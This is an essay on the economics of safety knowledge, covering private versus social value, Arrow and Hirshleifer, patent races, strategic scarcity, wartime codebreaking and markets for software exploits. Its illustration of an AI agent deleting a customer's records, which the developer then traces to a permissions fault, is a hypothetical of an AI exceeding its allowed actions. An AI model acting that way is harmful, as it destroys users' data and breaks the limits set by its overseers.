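# The private and social value of safety-relevant knowledge

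## What private and social value mean for safety knowledge

The economics of information treats knowledge as a good that people produce, hold, sell and give away. It has long distinguished the private value of a piece of knowledge, which is what it is worth to whoever has it, from its social value, which is what it is worth to everyone. Either can be much larger than the other, and the difference matters a good deal when the knowledge concerns a dangerous technology. A chemical firm may learn how to stop a reaction from running away, or an AI developer may learn how to catch a model that is about to do damage. Each firm decides how hard to look for such knowledge, and whether to share it, mostly according to what the firm itself stands to gain, even though the amount of harm everyone else escapes depends on how many firms use it.

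Safety-relevant knowledge is knowledge that changes how likely or how bad an accident or misuse is. Like other knowledge, it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not use it up. Stiglitz (2008), in *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights*, contrasts knowledge with a chair, which seats one person, and borrows Jefferson's image of a candle that lights another without losing its own light. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, makes the same point about software and algorithms. Once such knowledge exists, society benefits most if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on.

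A non-rival good can still be kept secret. If a developer withholds a safety technique, its rivals go without it. Sharing the technique would leave the developer's own systems just as safe, but the developer would lose its lead.

The private value of a piece of knowledge is what it is worth to the actor who holds it, including what it lets that actor take from others. Its social value is what it is worth to everyone together. Transfers cancel out of social value because one actor gains what another loses, as when a customer's fee goes to one firm instead of another. The transfer gain is the part of private value that is another actor's loss. The term is close to "distributive transfer gain", which Hirshleifer (1971) used in *The Private and Social Value of Information* to explain why people may spend too much on finding things out.

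Two further terms describe incentives. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's benefits that its discoverer can capture. A firm that halves the number of explosions at its plant saves on repairs, but it cannot charge the neighbours for the damage they avoid. The prize for being first is the difference between an actor's payoff if it makes the discovery and its payoff if a rival does. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes a close counterpart in a model by Gilbert and David Newbery, in which a monopolist and a newcomer bid for the patent on a new technology. The monopolist keeps its monopoly profit if it wins and has to share the market if it loses. It will bid up to the difference between its profits in the two cases, which can be large even when the new technology would add little to what it already earns.

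### Four kinds of safety knowledge

One mishap can yield every kind of safety knowledge. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records. The developer writes up what happened (an incident report), traces the deletion to a fault in how the agent reads its permissions (a known flaw), measures how often the fault appears (a test result), and develops training that removes it (a method).

Methods are closest to what economists usually mean by an invention. Many actors can use the same method, and each use prevents some harm, so a method's social value starts at zero and grows as more actors apply it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), methods that already existed could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If that is right, part of the shortfall comes from failure to adopt existing methods, and finding more methods will not fix that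 part.

Knowledge of a flaw is useful both to people who would repair it and to people who would exploit it, and it has a market price. *Vulnerability Bazaar* (McKinney, 2007) describes exclusivity as a key factor in what a software vulnerability is worth, and notes that the value disappears once the flaw is public. *Zero-day sales not 'fair'* (The Register, 2007) recounts how the security researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint for a friend. He guessed that a company might pay up to $20,000 and a government agency perhaps $50,000, and he negotiated one buyer up to $12,000. Microsoft then released a fix, which made PowerPoint's users safer but destroyed the private value of Miller's knowledge, and the deal collapsed.

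Test results have value only through the decisions they change. A reassuring result helps a developer sell its product. A worrying result may have negative value for the developer that holds it, because acting on it takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The worrying result is probably more useful to a customer or regulator than the reassuring one.

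Incident reports differ from other safety knowledge because they describe events nobody set out to produce. After an accident, the firm involved usually knows a fair amount about what happened, so the knowledge takes little effort to obtain. But a firm that reports the accident bears the embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while the lesson mostly benefits others. The 2026 Singapore statement therefore calls for more reporting, and for sharing even among competitors where it is needed.

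### Arrow's argument that markets undersupply knowledge

The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is the classic account of why private actors produce too little knowledge. Arrow starts from three known reasons why competitive markets can fail and finds that all three apply to invention.

One is uncertainty. Nobody can predict what research will turn up, so a cautious firm will avoid some projects that would be worth doing on average. Insurance could remove that caution in principle, but an insurer cannot easily tell bad luck from lack of effort, and a researcher fully insured against failure has less reason to succeed.

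Safety knowledge is also what economists call indivisible. A discovery costs the same to make whether one plant uses it or a thousand do, and sharing it costs almost nothing. The right price for users is therefore close to zero, but at that price the discoverer earns almost nothing back.

The last is weak appropriability. Using information tends to reveal it, staff take it with them when they change jobs, and ideas have no clean legal boundary. Arrow gives the example of elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that property, any other inventor who is prompted to examine chemically related metals, and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent would let the original inventor charge all of them. Appropriability is weakest for basic research, whose main use is in further research.

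Arrow concludes from this that a free-enterprise economy will underinvest in research. He also concludes that, to the extent a firm captures the value of its discovery, others will use the discovery too little. Stronger property rights therefore reduce underinvestment but worsen underuse. Underuse of a safety method means accidents at the firms that did not pay for it.

Arrow's arithmetic also shows how the benefit of an invention is divided between the inventor and consumers. If an invention lowers the unit cost in a competitive industry from *c* to *c′*, and the inventor charges a royalty on every unit, the price cannot rise above *c*, because producers could go back to the old process. When the saving is modest, the inventor sets the royalty at *c* − *c′*, the price stays at *c*, and the inventor collects all the benefit that actually arises. When the saving is large, the most profitable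 price is below *c*, so consumers gain something that the inventor doesn't collect. From this, Arrow tentatively infers a bias against major inventions.

Safety knowledge fits this scheme less well than cheaper steel does, which makes the shortfall worse. The royalty reaches only people who buy the product, and many of the people a safety method protects are not in the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent. The victim bears the harm but may never have dealt with the developer. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

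Two recent papers apply Arrow's reasoning to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory AI safety research because it has high upfront costs and large spillovers. It favours public grants, and suggests that compulsory insurance through a mutual company owned by the AI firms could work as a joint research venture. *Position* (2025) proposes that frontier AI laboratories release small "analog" versions of their models, and describes these releases as a public good that outside researchers could build on. Both arguments deduce the shortfall from theory rather than measuring it.

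### Selling knowledge without giving it away

A discoverer who cannot use a method widely might hope to sell it, but Arrow found what he called a fundamental paradox in selling information. A buyer does not know what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. A buyer who must decide without seeing the information may offer the average value of information of that kind. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a game theory paper, adds that sellers of the best information get a bad deal at that price and leave the market.

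*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the story of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors find their longitude at sea. He showed the device to claim a reward, then spent decades fighting officials who had little reason left to pay. The paper proposes that the buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs programs without letting anyone outside read their data. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain. If they fail to agree, the system deletes everything.

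Suppose, in their model, that an inventor could earn 40 from an idea alone, and that the idea would be worth 100 with the buyer's investment. Without protection she reveals nothing and earns 40. Inside the secure hardware the agents split the extra 60 equally, so she gets 70 and the buyer gets 30. The result holds only for secrets below a certain value, above which the hardware providers would find it worthwhile to collude and steal them. It also requires agents that can judge the idea. That may be the harder condition for a safety method, because somebody may have to run it on a real system for a long time to learn whether it prevents rare accidents. Even a perfect sale between two firms brings in no money from the bystanders whom the method protects.

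Arrow's argument leaves room for firms to profit from ideas that anyone may copy, and Bostrom lists several ways they can. The originator has an exclusivity period before rivals copy the discovery or make it themselves. The idea may also increase the value of something the firm owns, as when a mining company invents a way to reach ore that it already holds. An open laboratory can hire more easily because researchers like to work where they can publish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 statement, also points to "areas of mutual interest", safety information that developers would want to share widely for their own sake. Private interest can sometimes lead to too much openness. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when developers should release AI systems for anyone to download, finds that a laboratory may restrict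 access too much to protect its subscription revenue, or release too freely to undercut a competitor while outsiders bear the harm from misuse.

### The value of having it earlier

Stiglitz argues that the social return to a discovery is the benefit of having it earlier than it would otherwise have come. If a method prevents ten serious accidents a year, and another laboratory would have published it eighteen months later, the finder's contribution is to have prevented fifteen accidents, however many decades the method stays in use.

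A patent instead gives the whole value of an invention to whoever comes first. Stiglitz uses the human genome as an example. By the early 1990s a public project was on course to decode it, but private firms still spent heavily to get there slightly sooner, because a firm that identified a gene even a day ahead could patent it. One company patented a breast cancer gene, and the test for it then cost several thousand dollars.

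*Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that getting an answer early matters little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy but a lot for AI safety. If a safety method arrives after an accident it would have prevented, the value of preventing that accident is lost.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers compete, and one of them discovers a method that makes accidents rarer. When a developer uses the method, the accidents it avoids are worth 10 to itself, 5 to its rival (an accident at one firm may frighten the other's customers too) and 25 to the public. If only one developer has the method, it also gains customers worth 50 from its rival. Assume that nobody else would have found the method during the period in question, and ignore the cost of research for now.

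| | Discoverer | Rival | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method kept secret | 60 | −45 | 25 | 40 |
| Method published | 15 | 15 | 50 | 80 |

If the discoverer keeps the method secret, it gains 10 from safety and 50 from customers who leave its rival. The rival gains 5 from the discoverer's use of the method but loses the 50. If the discoverer publishes, both firms use the method and no customers move. Each firm then gains 10 from its own use and 5 from the other's, and the public's benefit is twice what it was under secrecy.

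When the method is kept secret, its private value of 60 is larger than its social value of 40. The discoverer captures only 10 of that 40, and the other 50 of its payoff is gained through transfers. When the method is published, its private value is smaller than its social value, and the discoverer receives 15 out of 80.

Under secrecy, the prize for being first is 60 − (−45) = 105. Customers account for 100 of that, because the firm that is first gains 50 and avoids losing 50. Safety accounts for the remaining 5. More generally, if a firm values its own use of the method at *s*, its rival's use at *r*, and the customers at stake at *T*, the prize is *s* − *r* + 2*T*. Under publication, the prize is 15 − 15 = 0, because each firm does equally well whoever makes the discovery.

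Let the research cost 50. If the method would be published, it is worth 30 more to society than it costs, but neither developer will pay 50 to gain 15. If the finder can keep it secret, both may try. Suppose each has an even chance of finding it when both try, and that a firm that drops out leaves the discovery to its rival. Staying in then raises a firm's expected payoff by half the prize, or 52.5, which is just enough to justify the cost, so together they spend 100 on something worth 40 to society. *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games* (Dasgupta, 1988) names both patterns in its title.

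Most real cases fall between the two rows of the table. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) studies two firms where the loser may benefit from the winner's discovery, and finds that the usual conclusions about research rivalry then need not hold. The example works the same way. If the benefits arrive evenly over the period, and the rival copies the method halfway through and then stops losing customers, the discoverer ends up with 37.5 and the rival with −15. The prize falls to 52.5, half of its value under full secrecy, and the total rises from 40 to 60.

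## Why being first can pay more than the discovery is worth

In the worked example, 100 of the 105 gained by being first came from customers changing firms. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this kind of gain on its own in 1971, when most economists followed Arrow in expecting too little research. Hirshleifer pointed out that whoever learns something first can use it to take wealth from people who have not learned it yet. This encourages more research, because the knowledge can be worth paying for even if society has no use for it.

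### Foreknowledge and discovery

Hirshleifer divided knowledge about the world into two types. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather, and its only advantage is the head start. Discovery is recognising something that is already true but will stay hidden until somebody works it out. His examples are the properties of materials, the laws of physics and the millionth digit of π.

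Knowing in advance whether a particular dam will survive the spring floods is foreknowledge, because everybody will know by summer. Learning how to build dams that survive larger floods is discovery. Knowledge of a flaw in an existing dam is foreknowledge if the water would eventually have risen high enough to expose the flaw, and discovery if it wouldn't have.

### The corn example

Hirshleifer began with foreknowledge in a simple economy where it has no productive use. The only good is corn, which nobody can store or grow more of. Everyone has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the season is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone puts the chance of a good season at 0.6. People can trade claims, which are promises to deliver a unit of corn next year only if the season is good, or only if it is bad.

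Each person's utility is the natural logarithm of the corn he eats now plus the expected logarithm of what he eats next year. With logarithms, an extra unit means less to someone who already has plenty, so people dislike risk. Without any news, expected utility is

ln 100 + 0.6 ln 200 + 0.4 ln 80 = 9.5370.

Because everyone is alike, the prices of claims must settle where nobody wants to trade. That happens when a claim on a good season costs 0.3 units of present corn and a claim on a bad one costs 0.5.

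Suppose one person learns privately that the season will be good. His claims on a bad season are worthless, but only he knows it. He sells all 80 of them at 0.5 each and uses the proceeds, 40 units of present corn, to buy 133.3 more claims on a good season. If he learns instead that the season will be bad, he sells his 200 claims on a good season and buys 120 more on a bad one. His expected utility before he gets the news is 10.2100, which is as good for him as having 40% more corn at both dates.

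He can do even better by speculating. When he learns that the season will be good, he spends his entire wealth, worth 200 at the old prices, on 666.7 claims on a good season, and then tells everyone. The price of those claims rises to 0.5, so his holding is now worth 333.3, and he sells half of it to eat more today. His expected utility becomes 10.8830, which is as good as having 96% more corn.

| | Corn now and next year, good season | Corn now and next year, bad season | Expected utility |
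|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person knows and trades | 100, 333.3 | 100, 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person knows and speculates | 166.7, 333.3 | 250, 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone knows | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 |

The community harvests the same amount of corn whatever anyone knows. Other people would have eaten the extra 133.3 units that the informed person eats after a good season, so his whole profit is a transfer gain. If everyone hears the news at once, prices adjust immediately, nobody can sell a worthless claim, and expected utility is still 9.5370.

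Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a lot to be the only one who has it. He compares the waste to that of mining gold for use as money, where a larger stock raises prices but is no more useful than a smaller one.

### Paying to keep news quiet

Public news is harmless in the corn example because everyone starts with the same holdings, but it can do harm when holdings differ. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and one farmer will harvest 150 units in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, while another will harvest the reverse. If they agree to share equally before anyone knows the weather, each will have 100 for certain. If a forecaster announces the weather first, the farmer with the larger harvest has no reason to share. Each farmer then faces an even chance of 150 or 50, which under logarithmic utility is only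 as good as a certain 86.6. Each would give up as much as 13 units to delay the forecast until they have traded.

Hirshleifer derived this as a general result for risk-averse people in an economy without production. News that comes out before people trade adds a risk about who will be rich to the risk they already faced. An inspection showing which of two factories will burn down would have the same effect if the results came out before either owner bought insurance and neither could prevent the fire. If they could prevent it, the savings from doing so would have to be weighed against the lost insurance. People who have already made the trades they want have no reason to fear the news.

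People who disagree may even pay to produce information that costs more than it is worth to society. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run, where society gains $5 from learning which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse would not pay for the whole race himself. But two such owners can split the cost, and each then expects a profit of $40. They cannot both be right, and together they have spent $95 more than the result is worth. Rival research teams may do the same when each is sure that its own approach will win.

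It is unclear how often sensible people would bet like this, because anyone who offers a bet may know something they don't. *Information and Capital Markets* (1981), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, shows that rational people would not trade at all in a pure gambling market, even if some knew more than others. It attributes most stock-market trading to irrational investors and the people who take advantage of them. It still finds that the private returns to acquiring and spreading information differ markedly from the social returns.

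### When people can act on the news

Hirshleifer then let people respond to the forecast. Each person can give up one unit of present corn to grow 2.5 units for next year, but must choose in advance between a crop that grows only in a good season and one that grows only in a bad season. At the old prices, 2.5 claims on a bad season are worth 1.25 units of present corn and 2.5 claims on a good season are worth 0.75, so everyone plants for a bad season.

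Someone who learns privately that the season will be good gets richer without changing what anybody produces. He still plants for a bad season, even though planting for a good one would be useful, because he gains more by trading. He can sell his 2.5 claims on a bad season, which he knows are worthless, for 1.25 units of present corn, and that buys about 4.2 claims on a good season. If he had planted for a good season, he would have grown only 2.5 units.

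If everyone hears that the season will be good, prices change and everyone plants for it, so each person eats 202.5 units next year instead of 200. The news now has social value, but on average it adds only about 0.0075 to each person's expected utility. A person who alone has the news gains about 0.673, roughly ninety times as much, even without speculating.

That ratio compares the lone insider's profit with one other person's gain from the public news, though. Everyone who can use the news receives that gain, so the total exceeds the insider's profit when there are more than about ninety such people.

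These figures fit a conclusion Hirshleifer drew in *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (1967), an early version of the argument. He argued that people will tend to put too much effort into generating information and, very likely, too little into spreading it. He thought this supported patents, which reward inventors on condition that they publish, and added that subsidizing industrial espionage might also be wise.

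Hirshleifer's example of a discovery is an imagined alloy with a melting point high enough to make thermonuclear power cheap. Such an alloy is either possible or not, but nobody will find out unless somebody looks. Investors therefore go by the chance that someone will make it in time, which is lower than the chance that it is possible. A metallurgist who has made it in secret can profit much as the man with the corn forecast can, by buying into the businesses that cheap power will enrich and then announcing her result.

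Speculation gives the discoverer a reason to announce what she knows, and the announcement lets everyone else make better decisions. But speculation does not reward every kind of useful knowledge equally. *Incentives for Information Production in Markets Where Prices Affect Real Investment* (Dow, Goldstein and Guembel, 2007) studies traders who investigate a firm whose managers watch its share price. A trader who learns that a planned project is bad sells the firm's shares. If the selling is heavy enough, the firm cancels the project, the loss never happens, and the trader earns nothing. Knowledge about assets the firm already owns keeps its trading value, because the firm cannot cancel those.

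Dow and colleagues treat knowledge about existing assets as Hirshleifer's foreknowledge and knowledge about new projects as discovery. They find that foreknowledge pays better. A safety warning may also pay poorly, because someone who bets against a company over a dangerous upcoming product could make little or nothing if the company heeds the warning before launch.

### The cotton gin

Hirshleifer's historical example is the cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seed, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794. Whitney and his partners spent years pursuing people who copied it, mostly without success. Economists would usually treat this as a case of weak appropriability, where an inventor captures little of an invention's value, but would add that stronger rights would have had a drawback. The partners had planned to do all the ginning themselves, and if they had succeeded, cotton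 production would have grown much less.

But Whitney had other ways to profit, because he was the first to know that cotton was about to become far cheaper to process. He could have bought cotton land, or sites where the new traffic would pass, or bet on the prices of cotton and wool. Apparently he did none of this, although Hirshleifer thinks other people very likely did.

Hirshleifer distinguishes an invention's technological effects, which are improvements in what people can produce, from its pecuniary effects, which are shifts in wealth caused by price changes. The pecuniary effects only redistribute wealth. Economists had thought the ideal patent would let the inventor collect the whole technological benefit. But an inventor who held such a patent and also speculated on the price changes would collect more than the invention was worth.

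The two effects need not be of similar size. A minor change in locomotives might lead a railway to pick a different route, and land values would then move sharply along both routes. An inventor's gains from speculating are also limited, because he may have little money, he may struggle to sell the secret to richer backers, and he cannot insure against everything else that moves prices. Whitney could not even be sure that cotton would get cheaper. Hirshleifer therefore left open whether the gains from speculation would be more than enough to reward invention or would fall far short.

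*Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, a post on the blog Uneasy Money about Hirshleifer's article, concludes that the net social return to discovery is "almost certainly negative", which goes well beyond Hirshleifer's claims. Its better point is that Hirshleifer overstates the technological benefit of an invention when others would soon have made it anyway. This is Stiglitz's argument about the value of having a discovery earlier, and it strengthens Hirshleifer's case, because a discoverer can speculate on a short lead even if that lead does society little good.

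Hirshleifer lists slaves among the things whose value the cotton gin changed. His categories of technological and pecuniary effects don't cover what happened to the people whom planters forced to grow the extra cotton. A full count of social value would have to include it, just as it would have to include injuries to bystanders in an industrial accident.

### Patent races

Firms in a research race can profit at each other's expense without any speculation, since whoever finishes first gets a patent or a market that a rival would otherwise have had. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled such a race between identical firms. Each firm makes a single payment *x* for research, which buys a success rate of *h(x)* per year. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, worth *W*. If the rivals' success rates add up to *a*, and the firm discounts future income at a rate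 *r*, its expected profit is

*W* × *h(x)* / (*a* + *h(x)* + *r*) − *x*.

A firm that spends more is likely to finish sooner, which makes every rival less likely to win. Each firm ignores its rivals' losses, so it spends more than would be best for the group. Too many firms also enter, because each one joins as long as it expects to cover its own costs.

Suppose the prize is 100, each firm runs one research team at a cost of 10, and a team's success rate equals the discount rate, say 10% a year.

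| Teams | Expected winnings per team | Expected winnings of all teams | Cost of all teams | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 20 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Two teams are best, because a third would cost 10 and add only 8.3 to the total by bringing the discovery forward. The third team joins anyway because it can expect to win 25, of which the other 16.7 comes out of what the first two teams expected to win. Teams keep joining until there are nine, and by then research costs as much as the discovery is worth.

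The example so far assumes that society gains only what the winner gets. Suppose instead that the discovery is worth 1,000 to everyone together, while the prize is still 100. Nine teams is then exactly the right number. If the discovery is worth 2,000, society would want thirteen teams, so the race attracts too few. Racing tends to produce too much research and spillovers too little, so whether a race attracts too many or too few teams depends on how much of the discovery's value the winner captures.

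A race also affects which projects firms choose. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can raise innovation beyond the social optimum, and that firms in the market may do research too fast and take too little risk, where risk is the chance that a project fails. For safety research, the lack of risk-taking may matter more than the excess speed if the methods that would prevent the worst accidents are also the least certain to work.

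*What Causes Over-investment in R&D in Endogenous Growth Models?* (Denicolò and Zanchettin, 2014) shows that taking business from an incumbent cannot by itself cause excessive research in the standard models of economic growth. To see the reasoning, suppose a firm makes a product for 8 and sells 100 units at 10, for a profit of 200. A newcomer finds a way to make the product for 7 and takes the market by charging just under 8. The old firm loses its 200, but customers save about 200, and the newcomer's profit of about 100 comes entirely from its lower costs. Any excessive research must therefore have another cause, which may be the winner-takes-all effect in Loury's race, or monopoly power that holds wages down and so makes researchers too cheap to hire.

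*Innovation*, a handbook survey by Bryan and Williams, gives the example of a heart drug that is only slightly better than existing ones but captures nearly the whole market. If prices hardly fall, patients gain little from the switch, and most of the new firm's profit is profit its rivals have lost. The worked example in the previous section also assumes weak price competition, since the discoverer gains customers worth 50 only if the rival does not cut its prices to keep them.

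Patent-race models also tend to assume that every firm sees the same opportunity. Erkal and Scotchmer (2009), in *Scarcity of Ideas and R&D Options*, assume instead that ideas come to different people at random times and cost different amounts to carry out. Someone with an expensive idea may go ahead even though a cheaper one would have turned up soon, because the cheaper one would probably have occurred to somebody else. Society should therefore cap the reward, and set the cap higher when ideas are rare.

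Suppose an innovation is worth 100, the cost of an idea is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the discount rate is 5%. The formula then gives a reward of about 36 if an idea arrives every two years on average, and about 73 if one arrives every twenty. When nobody knows how rare ideas are, the reward should rise as the years pass without success. If only one laboratory has an idea of how to solve a safety problem, there is little racing to discourage, so the case for paying that laboratory well is stronger.

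Bryan and Williams say that theory alone cannot settle whether an unregulated market produces too much or too little innovation. They add that in empirical studies of research in general, social returns are well above private ones, even after allowing for racing and business stealing.

### Safety knowledge is productive

Someone might object that Hirshleifer's argument has little to do with safety. Private knowledge is socially worthless in the corn example because nobody there can act on it, but safety knowledge is meant to be acted on. Even a forecast is productive in safety work, because an engineer who learns that a boiler is about to burst can shut it down, whereas nobody can change next year's weather.

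The objection does refute the result that the social value is zero, because a firm that finds a safer method will normally use it in its own plant. In the worked example, the public gained 25 even when the discoverer kept the method secret.

People do not always use what they know to make things safer. Suppose a plant's owner learns of a hidden defect that will cause damage worth 60 and would cost 10 to repair. Buyers who believe the plant is sound would pay 100 for it. The owner nets 90 if he repairs the defect before selling, but 100 if he sells without mentioning it. The repair would save society 50, but he skips it for the same reason that Hirshleifer's farmer keeps planting for a bad season. Liability for the damage or an inspection by the buyer would change his calculation.

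With safety knowledge too, the transfer gain adds to the effort people put into being first whenever early knowledge lets its holder win customers, unload a bad asset or secure a patent. Whether the total effort is then too large or too small depends on how much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it. That share varies, so the same industry could easily spend too much on some safety research and too little on other kinds. A safety feature that customers can see and will switch firms to get may attract more research than it is worth. A method that mainly protects bystanders wins hardly any customers, so the transfer gain does little to offset the shortfall that Arrow described.

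## Knowledge that is valuable because others lack it

A safety feature wins customers from rivals only until they offer it too. Hirshleifer's corn forecast likewise enriched one person because nobody else had heard it. Other knowledge keeps its value no matter how many people have it, and some is worth more to each person once everyone has it.

Let *v(n)* be the value of a piece of knowledge to one holder when *n* actors hold it. The knowledge is strategically scarce when *v* falls as *n* rises. "Strategically scarce" is not a standard term in economics. Holding knowledge here means being able to use it, so competitors who can read a patent but are not allowed to use the invention are not holders.

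In the worked example with two developers, the discoverer gets *v(1)* = *s* + *T* = 60 under secrecy and *v(2)* = *s* + *r* = 15 under publication. The method is strategically scarce exactly when the customers at stake, *T*, are worth more to the holder than its rival's safer operation, *r*. The holder's gain from its own use, *s*, is the same in both cases, so a method can be extremely useful to the firm that discovers it without being strategically scarce.

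With more than two developers, *v* can fall at first and then rise. Suppose there are five. Each holder gains 10 from using the method and 5 from each other holder's use. Each developer without the method loses customers worth *L*, and the holders divide those customers equally. Then

*v(n)* = 10 + 5(*n* − 1) + *L*(5 − *n*)/*n*.

| Developers with the method | *v* when *L* = 50 | *v* when *L* = 4 | *v* when *L* = 0 |
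|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 26 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 22.7 | 20 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 26 | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When *L* is 50, each additional holder of the knowledge makes the others worse off. When *L* is 4, a lone discoverer loses 5 by telling one rival but gains 4 by telling all of them at once. An industry-wide agreement could therefore succeed where sharing with one competitor at a time would not.

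Strategic scarcity gives a holder a reason not to give knowledge away, but the holder may still sell it. In the two-developer example, sharing worsens the discoverer's position by 45 and improves the rival's by 60, from −45 to 15. Any price between 45 and 60 would benefit both, if they could solve Arrow's problem of selling information without first revealing it. The holder could also trade knowledge for something other than money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a technological leader shares some discoveries in return for a laggard's agreement not to pursue another kind of technology.

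### Rarity, secrecy, positional goods and information hazards

Knowledge is rare when few people have it, and strategically scarce when its value would fall if more people had it. Suppose only three engineers know why an old type of valve sticks in cold weather, and nobody else has ever asked. Their knowledge is rare but not strategically scarce, because they would lose nothing by explaining it.

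Firms also keep secrets for reasons other than strategic scarcity. A firm may hide an accident because it fears lawsuits, even though the lesson would be just as useful to the firm if every rival learned it. Reporting the accident anonymously would remove most of the reason to hide it, whereas a firm that anonymously published a strategically scarce method would still lose its lead.

Positional goods are a closer comparison. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976 without defining it clearly, and Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) distinguishes his meaning from two later ones. On Tyssedal's reading, Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Master paintings and leadership jobs. The economist Robert Frank means goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind, such as a good suit. The philosophers Harry Brighouse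 and Adam Swift mean goods whose value to their owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution, such as education when people compete for jobs.

Knowledge cannot be positional in Hirsch's sense, because copies cost almost nothing. Brighouse and Swift's sense fits better. Tyssedal argues that goods that are positional in their sense often matter because they give access to goods that are positional in Hirsch's, as schooling does when attractive jobs are scarce. The safety method in the worked example also does this, by helping its holder win some of a limited number of customers.

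But knowledge can be valuable because others lack it even when its holders do not compete for rank. Hirsch also described goods that crowding spoils, such as a quiet tourist destination. Knowledge of a software flaw loses value to attackers in a similar way, because each extra attacker who uses the flaw makes it more likely that somebody will notice and fix it.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Its list includes a "competitiveness hazard", the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by learning something, and an "enemy hazard", the same risk with an enemy. These two come close to describing strategic scarcity from the holder's point of view. Other hazards on the list, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, threaten people who never held the information.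 In the worked example, publication is a hazard to the discoverer, who loses 45, but a gain to society, because the total benefit doubles from 40 to 80.

### Broken ciphers

Codebreaking is an extreme case of strategic scarcity, because a broken cipher is valuable only while the enemy keeps using it. It also shows that the number of people who hold knowledge can be a poor guide to its value. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes how Polish codebreakers reconstructed the wiring of Germany's Enigma cipher machine in the 1930s and, when invasion threatened, passed their techniques to Britain and France. The Poles lost little by sharing, since the British and French wanted to read German messages for the same purpose. If Germany had learned that Enigma was broken, the techniques would have lost most of their value.

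Therefore *n* has to count particular actors. Knowledge that a cipher is broken is strategically scarce with respect to the cipher's owner, because it loses value if the owner learns of it. Sharing it with allies usually doesn't reduce its value, although each ally is one more place from which the secret can leak.

The risk of discovery also limits how much a holder can use the knowledge. British and American commanders could act on Enigma messages only if they had a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, to serve as a cover story. Discovery could have cut off the Allies' access to the messages, as a change of machine did in 1942. According to Ratcliff, the German navy introduced a new version of Enigma for its submarines that February, and British codebreakers could not read that traffic again until December.

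Germany had a similar secret. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, an American naval intelligence account, describes how the Germans read the cipher that Britain and the United States used for Atlantic convoys, and sent submarines to intercept the ships. American analysts, who were reading German submarine messages, began to suspect this in February 1943 and proved it in May by matching three German messages to particular Allied dispatches. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June.

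According to The Independent's *Revealed*, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park knew by August 1942 that Germany had broken the Admiralty's cipher, but the Admiralty did not change it for another ten months, and thousands of people died at sea as a result. The secret remained valuable to Germany after the British discovered it because the Admiralty kept using the cipher.

Britain had given away a comparable advantage in 1927. After police raided the Soviet trade delegation in London, the government published intercepted Soviet telegrams to justify breaking off relations. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the result counter-productive, since the Soviets switched to encryption that Britain could not break. Coldspur's *Sonia's Radio*, an article on a historian's website, adds that the new system still defeated British codebreakers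 during the Second World War.

### Software flaws, aircraft and deployment

Knowledge of an unpatched software flaw, like knowledge of a broken cipher, is valuable to an attacker because others lack it. The security company Trend Micro's study of criminal markets, *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, found that attacks on unpatched flaws typically sold for more than $5,000. Some kept selling at much lower prices after the patch, presumably because many users are slow to install patches.

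An attack also loses value when a second attacker has it. *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a government that buys an attack cannot be sure it is the only customer, even if the seller promised exclusivity. Another buyer may use the attack and expose it, so each buyer has a reason to use it sooner and less prudently. Attackers who find the same flaw independently add to this pressure.

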